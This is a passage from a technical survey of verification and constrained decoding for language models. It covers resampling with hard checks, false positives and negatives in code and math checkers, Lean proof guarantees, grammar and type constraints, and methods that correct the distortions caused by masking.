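The same experiments show how much the check contributes. On a sample of problems from MATH, a set of competition mathematics questions, coverage rose from 82.9% with 100 attempts to 98.4% with 10,000. When majority voting or a reward model had to choose an answer without access to the reference answers, the larger improvement over that range was from 40.5% to 41.4%. The generator produced correct answers to nearly every problem, but often too rarely for these methods to find them.

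Average success rates can overstate how much resampling helps. Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, reanalysed the MATH samples and found that Llama-3-8B-Instruct solved a problem 27% of the time on average. Ten attempts gave 61% coverage, rather than the 96% expected if every problem were equally hard, because the model almost never solved 44 of the 128 problems.

### Checked search in 2026

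Formal proof has advanced the furthest since then. PutnamBench contains 672 Lean problems from the Putnam, a mathematics competition for university students. In January 2026, the company Logical Intelligence announced in a post cited by *h1* (2026) that its prover Aleph had solved the benchmark. *Numina Fuse* (2026) gives the leaderboard at the end of September, when Aleph and three other provers had solved all 672 problems with the answers provided, and Midas Prover had solved all 672 in a version without answer placeholders. The benchmark can therefore no longer tell the best systems apart.

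Open problems are still much harder. *LeanMarathon* (2026) reports that AlphaProof Nexus, a search system that writes Lean proofs, resolved 9 of 353 problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős (2.5%) and 44 of 492 conjectures from the On-Line Encyclopedia of Integer Sequences (9%). These rates are low, but a reliable check makes such a search worthwhile because nobody has to read hundreds of failed proofs to find the successful ones.

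For software, Iyengar combined the published results of 175 systems on the 500 problems of SWE-bench Verified, a human-reviewed version of the bug-fixing benchmark. Each of 474 problems was solved by at least one system. This coverage is the most that a perfect selector could achieve by choosing among these systems' fixes, and no single search has been shown to reach it.

### Why failures are hard to rank

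A pass/fail check gives every failure the same score. An empty function and a function with one wrong sign both get 0, even though a small edit would fix the second. Likewise, if all completions of two prefixes have failed, the check gives no reason to prefer one prefix over the other.

Pass/fail rewards weaken Monte Carlo tree search on hard problems. Until a rollout passes, the average reward in the UCT formula is zero on every branch. Only the visit counts differ, so the search spreads its attempts evenly, as it would without any reward. Wei and colleagues describe 16 to 64 rollouts as typical for code generation. If one completion in a thousand succeeds, all 64 rollouts fail about 94% of the time.

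The search can get more information from the share of tests passed, a soft score, or by checking smaller parts of the answer.

### Checking parts of an answer

The search can run a partly written script after each complete statement. Suppose the third line of a script to analyse a table refers to a column that does not exist. Running the first three lines produces an error. Any later lines would never execute, so no continuation can repair the script, and the search can drop this prefix without generating the rest.

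This reasoning holds for statements that run in order at the top level of a script. It can fail inside a function, where an error may only mean that the generator has not yet written a helper that the code calls. The search then has to wait until the missing parts are complete.

PG-TD, a tree search for code, runs complete programs and uses the results to help choose between earlier prefixes. According to Wei and colleagues, its selection formula also includes the generator's probabilities, so the search has some basis for choosing between branches even when no program has passed.

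VerMCTS (Brandfonbrener and colleagues, 2024) checks unfinished programs. The generator writes in languages such as Dafny, where a program includes a formal specification of what it should do and a verifier tries to prove that the code meets it. Whenever the generator completes a part that can be checked, the verifier runs on the program so far. A failure counts against that branch of the search, while a pass gives it a score that is optimistic, because later parts may still fail.

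Proof assistants are especially well suited to stepwise checking. *AI for Mathematics* (2026) describes step-by-step proving as a search through a tree of proof states, each recording what remains to be proved. The generator proposes a tactic, a command such as "use induction on $n$", and the proof assistant Lean either produces the next state or returns an error, so the search can discard an invalid tactic immediately. If two sequences of tactics lead to the same state, the search can merge them to avoid proving the same thing twice, which is not possible with ordinary text.

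Lean can accept a step that makes the proof impossible to finish. Suppose the goal is to prove, for any number $x$, that $x\le 5$ or $x>5$. The tactic `left` chooses to prove the first option. Lean accepts it, but the remaining goal, $x\le 5$, is false for many values of $x$, so this branch can never succeed. When a tactic splits a goal into several subgoals, the branch fails if any one of them is impossible to prove.

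Provers therefore often combine the check with an estimate of which valid states are promising. The network in AlphaProof, Google DeepMind's prover, proposes tactics and estimates the value of each state. AlphaProof Nexus works on proof outlines with gaps. It calls AlphaProof to fill individual gaps and, according to *LeanMarathon*, uses rater agents to help select which outlines to develop. Other systems generate a whole proof and run the kernel at the end. This is simpler, but all failed proofs again look the same.

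### How false positives limit repeated sampling

Suppose correct answers always pass a check, and wrong answers pass with probability $f$, the false-positive rate. One attempt then produces a correct answer that passes with probability $p$, and a wrong answer that passes with probability $(1-p)f$. The share of accepted answers that are correct, called the precision, is

$$\frac{p}{p+(1-p)f}$$

With $f=5\%$ and $p=0.2$, the precision is $0.2/(0.2+0.04)$, or 83%. With $p=0.01$ it falls to 17%, because wrong answers are so common that the 5% of them that pass outnumber the correct ones. Sampling more answers makes it more likely that one passes, but the accepted answer still has only a 17% chance of being correct, because precision doesn't depend on the number of attempts.

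Iyengar gives an exact formula for a search that makes $N$ attempts and returns a random one of those that pass. If $s=p+(1-p)f$ is the chance that a single attempt passes, the search returns a correct answer with probability

$$\frac{p}{s}\left(1-(1-s)^N\right)$$

For $p=1\%$ and $f=5\%$, the results are:

| Attempts | At least one answer is correct | Search returns a correct answer | Search returns a wrong answer |
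|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 1% | 5% |
| 10 | 10% | 8% | 38% |
| 100 | 63% | 17% | 83% |
| 1,000 | over 99% | 17% | 83% |

A search with few attempts usually returns nothing, so the user knows it has failed, but a search with 100 attempts nearly always returns an answer, which is usually wrong. Hard problems need both the most attempts and the most accurate checks. At $p=1\%$, for example, the false-positive rate would have to fall from 5% to 0.2% to bring precision back up to 83%.

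### False positives in HumanEval and MBPP

Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, measured this effect on HumanEval and on MBPP, another set of short Python tasks. They used each benchmark's original tests as the check a search would run, then judged whether programs were really correct using HumanEval+ and MBPP+, which add many more tests to the same tasks. They generated at least 200 programs per task for HumanEval and 50 for MBPP, using models from several families.

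One false positive came from the HumanEval task about positive numbers. The program selected the right numbers but converted each to an integer, so it would return 2 for an input of 2.5. The original tests contained only integers, so they did not catch the mistake. Other programs passed despite failing on empty inputs or running too slowly on large ones.

The less accurate a model was on a single attempt, the larger the share of its accepted programs that were wrong. Some weak models' accepted programs were correct less often than GPT-4o's single unchecked attempts. Such models cannot match GPT-4o by resampling against these tests, no matter how many programs they generate.

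Iyengar reanalysed the same data and found that a larger share of wrong programs pass the tests when they come from stronger models. On HumanEval, the share ranged from 1.5% for Vicuna-7B to 31% for GPT-4o. This is compatible with the original finding by Stroebl and colleagues, who measured the share of passing programs that are wrong. That share can be lower for a stronger model because it writes far fewer wrong programs. For illustration, if the weaker model is right 10% of the time and the stronger one 90%, the precision formula gives 88% for the weaker model and 97% for the stronger.

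Stroebl and colleagues also asked how many attempts are worth making if a wrong program does harm. In their simulation, returning a correct program earned 1 point, returning nothing earned 0, and returning a wrong program lost between 0 and 8 points, with no penalty for computation. The best number of attempts was often below 10. When a wrong program lost 4 points, the best number was at most five for all four models in their main comparison, and when the penalty was high enough, it was better not to try.

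Extra attempts become riskier because tasks differ in difficulty. Easy tasks usually pass early, so those that remain after several failures are mostly hard. The paper models this with values based on Llama 3.1 8B on HumanEval. In the model, 58% of tasks are easy and the generator solves them 87% of the time, while it solves the hard ones 13% of the time. A quarter of wrong programs pass. The chances on each attempt, if all earlier ones have failed, work out as follows:

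| Attempt | The task is easy | A correct program passes | A wrong program passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 58% | 56% | 11% |
| 2 | 17% | 26% | 19% |
| 3 | 3% | 15% | 21% |

By the third attempt, a passing program is more likely to be wrong than right. If a wrong program does as much harm as a correct one does good, the search should stop after two attempts.

The best number of attempts varies a lot between models. For the Code Llama and Command families, the share of wrong programs rose much more slowly, so far more attempts were worthwhile when errors did little harm. Stroebl and colleagues could not explain this difference. The extended tests also contain errors. Gupta and Joshi report a study of MBPP in which inspection found that only about half of the apparent false positives were wrong programs. Stroebl and colleagues excluded 57 MBPP tasks with signs of faulty tests, but some of the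 false positives they counted may still be correct programs. That would change the size of the effect, though any check with false positives still limits what more attempts can achieve.

In everyday programming, the requested program usually has no tests, so a model may have to write those too, with very mixed results so far. Gupta and Joshi cite an audit in which 61.9% of the tests that a language model wrote to repair existing suites rejected a known correct solution. *Counterexample Generation via Per-Theorem Symbolic Verifiers* (2026) reports much better results on a narrower task. A model wrote programs to check proposed counterexamples to mathematical statements. One of the paper's authors reviewed 177 of the programs' decisions by hand and agreed with 99 of 101 acceptances and 74 of 76 rejections.

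### Correct answers that fail

Answer matchers tend to make the opposite error and reject correct answers. For example, a rule may fail to recognise that "3 hours" and "180 minutes" are the same. Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) tested three widely used matchers for mathematics in *From Accuracy to Robustness*. More than 99% of the answers the matchers accepted were correct, but on average they accepted only 86% of the correct answers, and 78% on the hardest dataset. They did worse on answers from stronger models, which can solve problems with more complex answers. On a set of general science questions, one matcher accepted 47% of the correct answers.

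Xin (2026), in *Where the Verifier Fails*, found that much simpler differences can also cause rejections. Xin rewrote reference answers in ways that cannot change their mathematical meaning, so every rejection was a mistake. Four matchers accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of the rewritten answers. Two configurations of the same software library gave different results for half of them. In one configuration, spaces and punctuation caused 93% of the failures on answer formats it was supposed to handle. *TinyV* (2025) identifies ordinary words in the response or the reference answer as another main cause.

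A search can make up for random rejections by sampling more. If a check rejects 14% of correct answers at random, the search needs about 16% more attempts on average. Sampling more does not help if the check always rejects a certain format and the generator always uses it. Real errors fall between these two cases. Gupta and Joshi report a correlation of 0.53 between a matcher's failures on eight answers to the same question, although differences in question difficulty may explain some of this.

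Tests for code also reject correct answers. Brown and colleagues ran the CodeContests tests on solutions that the benchmark lists as correct, and for 35 of 122 problems at least one of these solutions failed. Some problems have several valid outputs but the tests accept only one, and some test inputs break the problem's own rules. In SWE-bench Lite, 11.3% of problems had tests that could give different results for the same program. Reference answers can be wrong too. With 10,000 attempts at each of 128 school-level mathematics problems, Llama-3-70B-Instruct produced the reference answer to all but one, and the reference answer to that problem was incorrect.

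To recover correct answers that the rules had rejected, Huang and colleagues had a language model review only the rejected answers. With this second check, the share of correct answers accepted rose by about three percentage points, and precision stayed above 98%. But the search then also depends on a language model, which can be fooled in ways that fixed rules cannot.

### What a proof checker guarantees

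A proof checker comes closest to a check without false positives. Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman (2026) explain in *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* that the Lean kernel certifies that a given proof establishes a given formal statement. This guarantee holds however unlikely the generator was to find the proof and however many attempts it made. In the precision formula, $f$ is effectively zero, so false positives do not limit the gains from extra sampling.

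The software around the kernel can weaken this guarantee. In versions of Lean before 4.20.0, a bug allowed the command `apply?` to report success for proofs that had not passed the normal kernel check. At least three proofs reported for DeepSeek-Prover-V2 relied on this bug. Some commands also make a proof depend on Lean's compiler as well as its kernel, and a file can add the desired conclusion as an axiom. The Lean community has since released a stricter checking tool, `comparator`, which allows only a conservative set of axioms.

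A more basic limitation is that the formal statement may not express what its author meant. In Lean, subtraction on the natural numbers never goes below zero, so $0-1=0$. The statement $n-1+1=n$ is therefore false for $n=0$ if $n$ is a natural number, although it is true for all integers. Division by zero also gives zero instead of an error. Choosing the wrong type of number can make a true statement false or a difficult one trivial.

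Ammanamanchi and colleagues audited five Lean benchmarks and their variants, about 10,000 problems in total. Their automatic tools produced 4,833 findings, including 398 with a machine-checked proof of a fault. Many of the rest are only warnings, and the same problem can appear in several variants, so these numbers do not give an error rate. Some statements had contradictory assumptions, from which Lean can prove anything. Others were impossible to prove. One problem in the benchmark ProverBench gives the integer solutions of $x^2+y^2-1=4xy$ as

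$$x+u\sqrt3=(2+\sqrt3)^n,\qquad u=y-2x$$

For $n=1$ this gives $x=2$, $u=1$ and $y=5$, but then the left side of the equation is 28 and the right side is 40. The original problem had swapped $x$ and $u$. A search for a proof of this statement will use up its whole budget, however good the prover is.

Search on a question written in ordinary language faces the same risk, because a person or program must first translate the question into Lean. Gupta and Joshi cite a system that automatically translates answers into formal statements and then tries to prove them. Its precision was 84.5%.

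## Logical constraints: grammars, types and formulas

A logical constraint removes forbidden tokens before the generator can choose them, whereas a hard check usually tests an answer after it is written. Constraints help most when valid answers are rare. In *Constrained Sampling for Language Models Should Be Easy*, Anaya Gonzalez, Vaidya and colleagues (2025) asked Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct for test scripts for the database program SQLite, and only 2 of 500 samples followed the required grammar. At that rate, rejection sampling would need about 250 attempts for each valid script. When the grammar is applied during generation, every script that the generator finishes is valid.

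### From a grammar to the permitted tokens

Software can turn a simple pattern into a finite automaton, a set of states with rules for moving between them as characters arrive. The automaton for "a whole number followed by a semicolon" has only three rules: a digit moves it from the start state to a second state, another digit keeps it there, and a semicolon then moves it to the final state.

The software finds the permitted tokens by running each token in the vocabulary through the automaton from its current state. After `4`, it permits `2;`, which leads to the final state, but rejects `2a` because no rule covers the letter. The automaton has few states, so the software can compute the permitted tokens once for each state and then look them up during generation.

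Programming languages need more than this because brackets can nest to any depth, and an automaton with a fixed number of states cannot track that depth. A context-free grammar describes such nesting, and a pushdown automaton handles it with a stack that records which brackets are still open. The units of a grammar also rarely line up with a model's tokens. For example, the token `({` covers the end of one unit and the start of the next (Li, Rahili and Zhao, 2025, *Correctness-Guaranteed Code Generation via Constrained Decoding*). The software therefore has to keep track of half-finished units. Much of this work happens before generation starts, and *Flexible and Efficient Grammar-Constrained Decoding* (Park, Zhou and D'Antoni, 2025) made it about 18 times faster than earlier tools.

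Masking then applies the result. It sets the probability of every forbidden token to zero and rescales the rest so that they add up to one. If $A(s)$ is the set of tokens that may follow prefix $s$, the new probability of a permitted token $a$ is

$$q(a\mid s)=\frac{p(a\mid s)}{\sum_{b\in A(s)}p(b\mid s)}$$

If the generator assigns 30% probability to a semicolon, 10% to another digit and 60% to forbidden tokens, masking changes these to 75%, 25% and zero. The end-of-text token is allowed only when the text is complete. Every prefix can therefore still become a valid text, and every finished text is valid, but a generation can reach the token limit before it finishes.

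### Type checking during generation

A grammar catches only a small share of the mistakes in code. *Type-Constrained Code Generation with Language Models* (Mündler, He and colleagues, 2025) reports that syntax caused 6% of the compilation errors in programs written in TypeScript, a version of JavaScript with types. The other 94% were failures of type checking, which verifies, for example, that a function expecting text does not receive a number.

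An ordinary type checker cannot supply the mask because it expects a complete program, while the mask depends on whether an unfinished program can still become well typed. In one of the paper's examples, the generator has defined `num` as a number and has just written `parseInt(num`. Closing the bracket here would be an error because `parseInt` requires text. But the generator can still continue with `.toString()`, which converts the number to text.

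Mündler and colleagues find such continuations by searching a graph whose nodes are types and whose edges are operations that turn one type into another. If the search finds a path from "number" to "text", the generator is allowed to write the first operation on that path next. The search runs each time the generator has written part of an expression, alongside an automaton that tracks variables and their types.

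Running this check on every token in the vocabulary made every benchmark task exceed a five-minute limit. The system instead draws one token from the generator, checks it, and draws again only if the check fails. This gives the same probabilities as masking. With Gemma 2 2B, the first token drawn was valid 99.4% of the time, but generation still took 39% longer than without the constraint on HumanEval and 52% longer on MBPP.

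### Why masking distorts the distribution

Masking guarantees valid text, but it can change which valid texts are likely. *The Parser Already Knows* (Özgü, Wu and colleagues, 2026) shows this with strings of five bits. The grammar accepts 17 of them, 00000 and the 16 that start with 1.

Suppose the generator picks each bit at random, so that all 32 possible strings have probability 1/32. Restricting this distribution to the valid strings should leave them equally likely, so each should have probability

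$$\frac{1/32}{17/32}=\frac{1}{17}$$

Masking gives a different result. Both 0 and 1 can begin a valid string, so the mask leaves each with probability 1/2. After a 0, the mask removes every 1, so the generator has to write 0000 and produces 00000 half the time. Each string starting with 1 has a probability of $1/2\times1/16=1/32$, so 00000 is 16 times as likely as any other valid string.

| First bit | Generator's probability | Share of completions that are valid | Probability under masking | Correct probability |
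|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1/2 | 1/16 | 1/2 | 1/17 |
| 1 | 1/2 | 1 | 1/2 | 16/17 |

The mask checks only whether a valid completion exists, and ignores how likely the generator is to write one. Multiplying the second and third columns gives 1/32 and 1/2, and rescaling these to sum to 1 gives the correct probabilities. Masking leaves out the probability of a valid completion, which is the expected future reward when the reward is 1 for strings that satisfy the grammar and 0 for all others. The distortion can grow quickly with length. With twenty bits and the same rule, the all-zero string should appear once in 524,289 samples on average, but masking still produces it half the time.

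The same thing happens with real code. In *AdapTrack*, Li, Li and colleagues (2025) asked a model to complete a line that computes the rank of a matrix in version 2.0 of the PyTorch library. The model gave a probability of 57% to `matrix_rank`, which that version no longer has, 19% to the correct `linalg.matrix_rank`, and 0.2% to `matrix_power`, which does something else. Removing the outdated name should raise the correct one's probability to at least 45%.

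Under masking, the model could still begin with `matrix`, because `matrix_power` also begins that way, and it did so 60% of the time. The mask then blocked `rank`, which had over 99% of the probability at that point, leaving `power` as the most likely token. The final probability of `matrix_power` was 58%, nearly 300 times the model's original probability for it.

### Required words and look-ahead

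A mask is even less informative when the constraint requires a word to appear somewhere in the text. The word can still follow almost any prefix, so the mask permits nearly every token until the end. Zhang, Kung and colleagues (2024), in *Adaptable Logical Control for Large Language Models*, give the example of a sentence that must end in "in the park". With masking alone, the model wrote an unrelated phrase about a silhouette and then added the required words.

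NeuroLogic is a form of beam search for such constraints. Its input is a logical formula over required and forbidden phrases, for example

$$(\text{snow}\lor\text{snowing}\lor\text{snowy})\land(\text{car}\lor\text{cars})\land\neg\,\text{road}$$

This asks for some form of "snow", some form of "car", and no "road". The search drops candidates that have irreversibly broken a part of the formula, groups the others to keep the beam varied, and takes high-scoring candidates from each group. As Lu, Welleck and colleagues (2021) describe it in *NeuroLogic A\*esque Decoding*, the score of a prefix $s$ is

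$$\log p(s)+\lambda_1\max_{a}\frac{|\hat a|}{|a|}$$

Here $a$ is a required phrase that has not yet appeared in full, and $\hat a$ is the part of it at the end of the prefix. If the phrase is "apple tree" and the prefix ends in "apple", the fraction is one half. This rewards a partly written phrase, but not a word that makes a required phrase likely later.

The A\*-like version adds that credit. It generates a short continuation of each candidate, then adds a term to the candidate's score based on the highest probability that an unmet requirement reaches anywhere in the continuation. In the paper's example, the text must mention snow. "Summer" is the more likely next word, but "winter" makes "snow" much more likely a few words later, so the search ranks "winter" higher. The continuations can come from greedy decoding, a small beam search, or random sampling.

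Lu and colleagues tested both versions on CommonGen, where the task is to write a sensible sentence containing several given words. With a GPT-2 that had not been trained for the task, look-ahead raised the share of required words that appeared only slightly, from 96.7% to 97.1%. It improved the sentences more, raising human raters' overall score from 2.50 to 2.70. In a similar comparison, a GPT-2 trained for the task was given the words "cut", "piece", "use" and "wood". It wrote "Piece of wood used for cutting" without look-ahead and "A man cuts a piece of wood using a circular saw" with it. Neither version guarantees that every required word appears.

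### Companion models

A computer can calculate exactly how likely a hidden Markov model is to meet a constraint. At each position, the model is in one of a fixed number of hidden states, and the next token and next state depend only on the current state. A language model has no small set of states that would allow the same calculation.

Ctrl-G, the method of Zhang and colleagues, uses such a model as a companion to the generator:

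1. The generator writes a large set of samples, and the companion model learns to imitate them.
2. The user gives the constraint as a finite automaton.
3. For every pair of a hidden state and an automaton state, and every number of tokens left, the software calculates the chance of ending in an accepted state.
4. During generation, it multiplies the generator's probability for each next token by the companion's estimate that the finished text will satisfy the constraint.

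If the companion describes the generator perfectly, step 4 samples from the correct distribution. Errors in the companion affect how natural and varied the texts are, but the texts still satisfy the constraint, because the estimate is zero for any token that makes success impossible.

The computation needed to generate a text is proportional to $nmh^2$, where $n$ is the number of tokens, $m$ the number of transitions in the automaton and $h$ the number of hidden states. Zhang and colleagues used 32,768 hidden states with the seven-billion-parameter model TULU2-7B. The companion model had about two billion parameters and was trained on five million samples. It needs no further training when the constraint changes.

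On a task of inserting text into a story, the combination met every constraint on keywords and length, while GPT-4, which received the constraints only as instructions, met 36%. When the texts also had to receive a good rating from human judges, the figures were 79% and 24%. Each system produced 128 candidates per request and returned the most probable. Newer models follow such instructions better than GPT-4.

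The main limitation is that the automaton cannot express the unlimited nesting of a programming language, though it can express required phrases, word counts and combinations of these. Researchers have developed other ways to correct masking for grammars.

### Correcting masking by sampling

*Grammar-Aligned Decoding* (Park, Wang and colleagues, 2024) introduced ASAp, short for adaptive sampling with approximate expected futures. ASAp generates one text after another and records the dead ends it finds. At first it treats every unexplored prefix as certain to succeed, so its first sample comes from the same distribution as under masking.

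Suppose that first sample in the five-bit example is 00000. While generating it, ASAp finds that 01, 001, 0001 and 00001 are all dead ends. Their total probability under the generator is 15/32. Subtracting this from the 1/2 for strings starting with 0 leaves 1/32, while strings starting with 1 still have 1/2. From the second sample on, the probability that ASAp starts with 0 is therefore 1/17, which is correct.

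Real grammars have far more dead ends. *Approximately Aligned Decoding* (2024) compares ASAp to sampling without replacement, because ASAp has to find each error before removing it, and the number of possible errors can grow exponentially with length. Anaya Gonzalez and colleagues report that ASAp can need thousands of samples before starting to converge. Until then, it can do worse than masking, as it did on the SQLite scripts after 100 samples.

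*AdapTrack* uses the same kind of correction within a single generation. When it reaches a dead end, it recalculates the probabilities of the tokens it has already chosen and may go back to change one. In the PyTorch example, ruling out `matrix_rank` lowers the correct probability of starting with `matrix` from 60% to 0.55%, so the method keeps that start with a probability of 0.9% and otherwise chooses a different one.

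The improvement can be large when the generator can produce the right answer but starts with the wrong token. On 1,000 real uses of older TensorFlow library functions, Qwen2.5 Coder 7B chose the right function 21.7% of the time without a constraint, 35.6% with masking and 49.3% with backtracking.

Anaya Gonzalez and colleagues instead repair a finished text with Markov chain Monte Carlo, or MCMC, a family of methods that reach a target distribution through many random changes. Their sampler starts with a text generated under masking. As in energy-based decoding, it rewrites the text from a random point onwards, here again under masking. It accepts the new text $w'$ in place of the old text $w$ with probability

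$$\min\left\{1,\ \frac{p(w')\,q(w\mid w')}{p(w)\,q(w'\mid w)}\right\}$$

where $q(w'\mid w)$ is the probability of proposing $w'$ from $w$. A text that masking proposes too often therefore has a lower chance of acceptance.

The simplest variant always restarts from the first token. In the five-bit example, it always accepts a move from 00000 to a string starting with 1, but accepts the reverse move with probability 1/16. The probability of 00000 falls from an initial 50% to 27% after one step, 10% after three and 5.9% after ten, which is almost exactly 1/17.

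On the paper's benchmarks of formal expressions and parse trees, ten MCMC steps reduced the KL divergence by a factor of 2.1 to 5.1 compared with masking, with the restarting variant doing best. The better samples also helped with fuzzing, which looks for bugs by running a program on many unusual inputs. A fuzzing tool reached 33.7% of the branches in SQLite's code when it started from scripts corrected by MCMC, compared with 28.3% when it started from scripts generated with masking. But each step generates part or all of another text, so ten steps can take up to ten times as much generation as the first sample.

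### Learning the correction in advance

ASAp and MCMC repeat their computation for every new request, whereas SHIM (Özgü and colleagues) learns the correction once for each grammar and generator. SHIM uses two states that masking software already tracks: the parser's state, which records the position in the grammar, and the lexer's state, which records progress within the current word. In one of the paper's grammars, for example, the lexer's state after the letters `bv` shows that only the operators `bvand`, `bvor` and `bvlshr` remain possible.

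For training, the generator writes 1,000 texts without constraints. Each token, together with the parser and lexer states, becomes a training example labelled by whether the finished text was valid. A small model learns to predict this label, and training it takes at most five minutes. During generation, SHIM multiplies each permitted token's masked probability by the prediction. In the five-bit example, the ideal prediction would be 1/16 for a first bit of 0 and 1 for a first bit of 1. The mask still applies, so every finished text is valid.

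Özgü and colleagues tested SHIM with Mistral-7B on 14 grammars for formulas about binary numbers. They measured the KL divergence from the correct distribution, on which masking scores about 0.47 in the five-bit example. Their results average out as follows:

| Method | KL divergence | Seconds per text |
|---|---|---|
| Masking | 0.165 | 2.97 |
| ASAp | 0.351 | 16.62 |
| SHIM, small neural network | 0.035 | 3.64 |
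| SHIM, logistic regression | 0.038 | 2.52 |
| SHIM, using only the next token | 0.129 | 2.45 |

The two full versions came four to five times closer to the correct distribution than masking, and SHIM never took more than 1.25 times as long as masking. The logistic regression was faster than masking, probably because it avoided choices that force a long ending. The comparison with ASAp is less conclusive because the researchers stopped ASAp after 100 samples per grammar to limit computation, and it can need thousands.

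On SQL, ASAp took about 20 times as long as masking, and with the full SQL grammar it took 84 minutes for one query. In a smaller test that measured only running time, MCMC took 2.4 to 20 times as long as SHIM. SHIM was more accurate than masking on most of the four SQL queries tested, but less accurate on the only one that joined two tables. Four queries are too few to show how well SHIM works on SQL in general.

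A more faithful distribution also does not necessarily give better answers, because it preserves the generator's preferences, including its mistakes. *GrammarRL* (2026) compared greedy masked decoding with several sampling methods that used ten candidates each. On one task, none of the sampling methods was meaningfully better than greedy masking, and the most elaborate, sequential Monte Carlo, scored 0.236 against 0.339 for greedy masking. Sequential Monte Carlo also used a separate check of whether the output matched its source, so the correction for masking may not have caused the lower score. A similar combination of correction and checking raised accuracy in the text-to-SQL experiments of Loula and colleagues.

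### When constraints make code worse

All these corrections assume that the constraint accepts exactly the right texts. *The Alignment Problem in Constrained Code Generation* (Biagiola, Cesario and colleagues, 2026) calls a constrainer incomplete if it rejects some valid programs and unsound if it accepts some invalid ones. A TypeScript grammar that ignores types, for instance, is unsound because it accepts programs with type errors.

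The type constrainer of Mündler and colleagues covers only part of TypeScript, whose own compiler has over 427,000 lines of code. The constrainer leaves out user-defined types, imported code and forward references (uses of a function before its definition).

Biagiola and colleagues tested six models with 2 to 34 billion parameters, with and without this constrainer, on the 159 TypeScript problems in HumanEval. They also tested the weakest and strongest of the six on the 390 problems in MBPP. Each model attempted each problem ten times at each of three temperatures in both conditions, which gave about 104,000 programs. A program counted as correct if it passed all the benchmark's tests. Each attempt had a limit of 300 seconds or 1,000 tokens.

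Unconstrained generation produced more correct programs in all 24 combinations of model, benchmark and temperature, and the difference was statistically significant in 22. At the lowest temperature on HumanEval, Qwen2.5-32B solved 82.3% of the problems without the constraint and 72.3% with it. For Gemma 2 2B, the figures were 35.7% and 32.0%. The constraint helped some weaker models write more programs that compiled, but these programs were often wrong.

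For example, one task was to count palindromes, numbers that read the same in both directions. Without the constraint, Gemma 2 2B called a function `isPalindrome` and defined it further down, which TypeScript allows. The constrainer rejected the call because the function did not exist yet. The model had already written `is`, so it continued with `isNaN`, a built-in function that tests whether a value is not a number. The program compiled but gave wrong answers. In other attempts, the same substitution led the model to repeat itself until it ran out of time or tokens.

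Such rejections were common. Without the constraint, Gemma 2 2B wrote 4,231 HumanEval programs that compiled, and the constrainer would have rejected 982 (23%) of them. Only 8% to 17% of the model's unconstrained programs failed to compile, depending on the temperature, so the constrainer would have rejected more programs that compiled than there were programs that didn't.

### What explains the earlier positive results

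Mündler and colleagues had found the opposite with the same constrainer and the same six models. Compilation errors fell by about three quarters on HumanEval and by more than half on MBPP. The share of correct programs rose for every model on both benchmarks, with an average relative increase of 3.5% when the models wrote programs from scratch.

The main difference is when they applied the constraint. To estimate the effect of a constrainer that covers all of TypeScript, they first generated each program without one. They kept the program if it compiled and generated a new one under the constraint if it didn't. The constrainer therefore could not reject a program that already compiled, and replacing one that didn't compile could not lower the score, since such a program is always wrong. Biagiola and colleagues applied the constraint to every program, so its false rejections lowered their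 score.

*AdapTrack* also applied the constrainer to every program, after fixing several bugs in it, with mixed results. With greedy decoding, masking raised DeepSeek Coder 6.7B from 44.7% to 47.2% on HumanEval but lowered StarCoder2 7B from 56.7% to 52.1% on MBPP. A complete constrainer could not cause such a loss, because it would permit every token of a correct program and greedy decoding would produce the same program as before. With random sampling, for all four models tested, masking improved the chance that at least one of three programs was correct. Random sampling produces more invalid programs, so a constraint has more to fix. This experiment also restarted generations when the constrainer got stuck, which Biagiola and colleagues did not do.

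The two-stage procedure is itself a useful search method. The compiler acts as a hard check on each complete program, and the constraint helps only with programs that fail, so its possible gain is limited by how often the generator fails. When Mündler and colleagues generated programs for HumanEval, 16% of those from Gemma 2 2B failed to compile, compared with less than 3% of those from Qwen2.5-32B.

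### Results with a complete constrainer

Biagiola and colleagues tested a constraint that rejects no valid output, using TOML, a simple configuration file format whose grammar is small enough to cover in full. They gave three models 100 descriptions of TOML documents and measured how often the output matched the reference exactly.

| Model | No constraint | Complete grammar | Grammar that forbids a space before `=` |
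|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 31.3% | 48.1% | 28.6% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 40.3% | 41.3% | 39.7% |
| Qwen3-Coder-Next-80B | 62.5% | 62.5% | 1.9% |

The complete grammar improved the smallest model by 54% in relative terms and the 32-billion-parameter model by 2.5%. It made no difference to the largest model, which had syntax errors in only 0.2% of its outputs, excluding those that timed out.

The last column shows the effect of one missing rule. TOML allows both `name = 1` and `name=1`, which mean the same thing, but the incomplete grammar accepts only the second. The grammar can still express every document, yet the largest model's score fell by 97% because nearly all of its outputs ran into the time or token limit. Forbidding comments, or a shorthand for nested names, had almost no effect on any of the models. The damage thus depends much more on how likely a model is to write the forbidden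 text than on how many rules are missing.

Another way to get a complete constrainer is to design the programming language around it. Li, Rahili and Zhao created sLua, a simplified version of Lua in which every variable has a declared type. This leaves fewer possible readings of an unfinished program, so their parser can track all of them. It rejects type errors and calls to functions that do not exist, but still allows every semantically correct sLua program. They used it to generate new abilities for characters in a video game, where the code has to run without a programmer checking it first.

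## Soft scores computed without a trained judge

A soft score can rank answers that all fail a hard check. The kissing number problem, for example, is to find how many unit spheres can touch a central one without overlapping each other. A hard check rejects an arrangement whether two spheres overlap slightly or a hundred pairs overlap badly. *Mathematical Exploration and Discovery at Scale* (Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues, 2025) gives each pair of spheres whose centres are a distance $d<2$ apart a penalty of $2-d$, and adds up the penalties. A search can lower this total step by step until almost no overlap remains.

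Such an ordering helps only if answers with better scores are closer to a correct answer, or easier to turn into one.

### The generator's own probability

Search procedures usually score a text by adding the logarithms of its token probabilities, which the generator computes anyway. Each extra token lowers the total, which puts longer texts at a disadvantage. Ten tokens with a probability of 0.9 each have a combined probability of about 0.35, while thirty tokens with 0.95 each have about 0.21, although the generator was more confident about every token in the longer text. Dividing the sum of logarithms by the number of tokens ranks the longer text higher.

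A high probability means that a text is typical of what the generator writes, so common mistakes, such as the outdated function name in the PyTorch example, also score well.

### Agreement among samples

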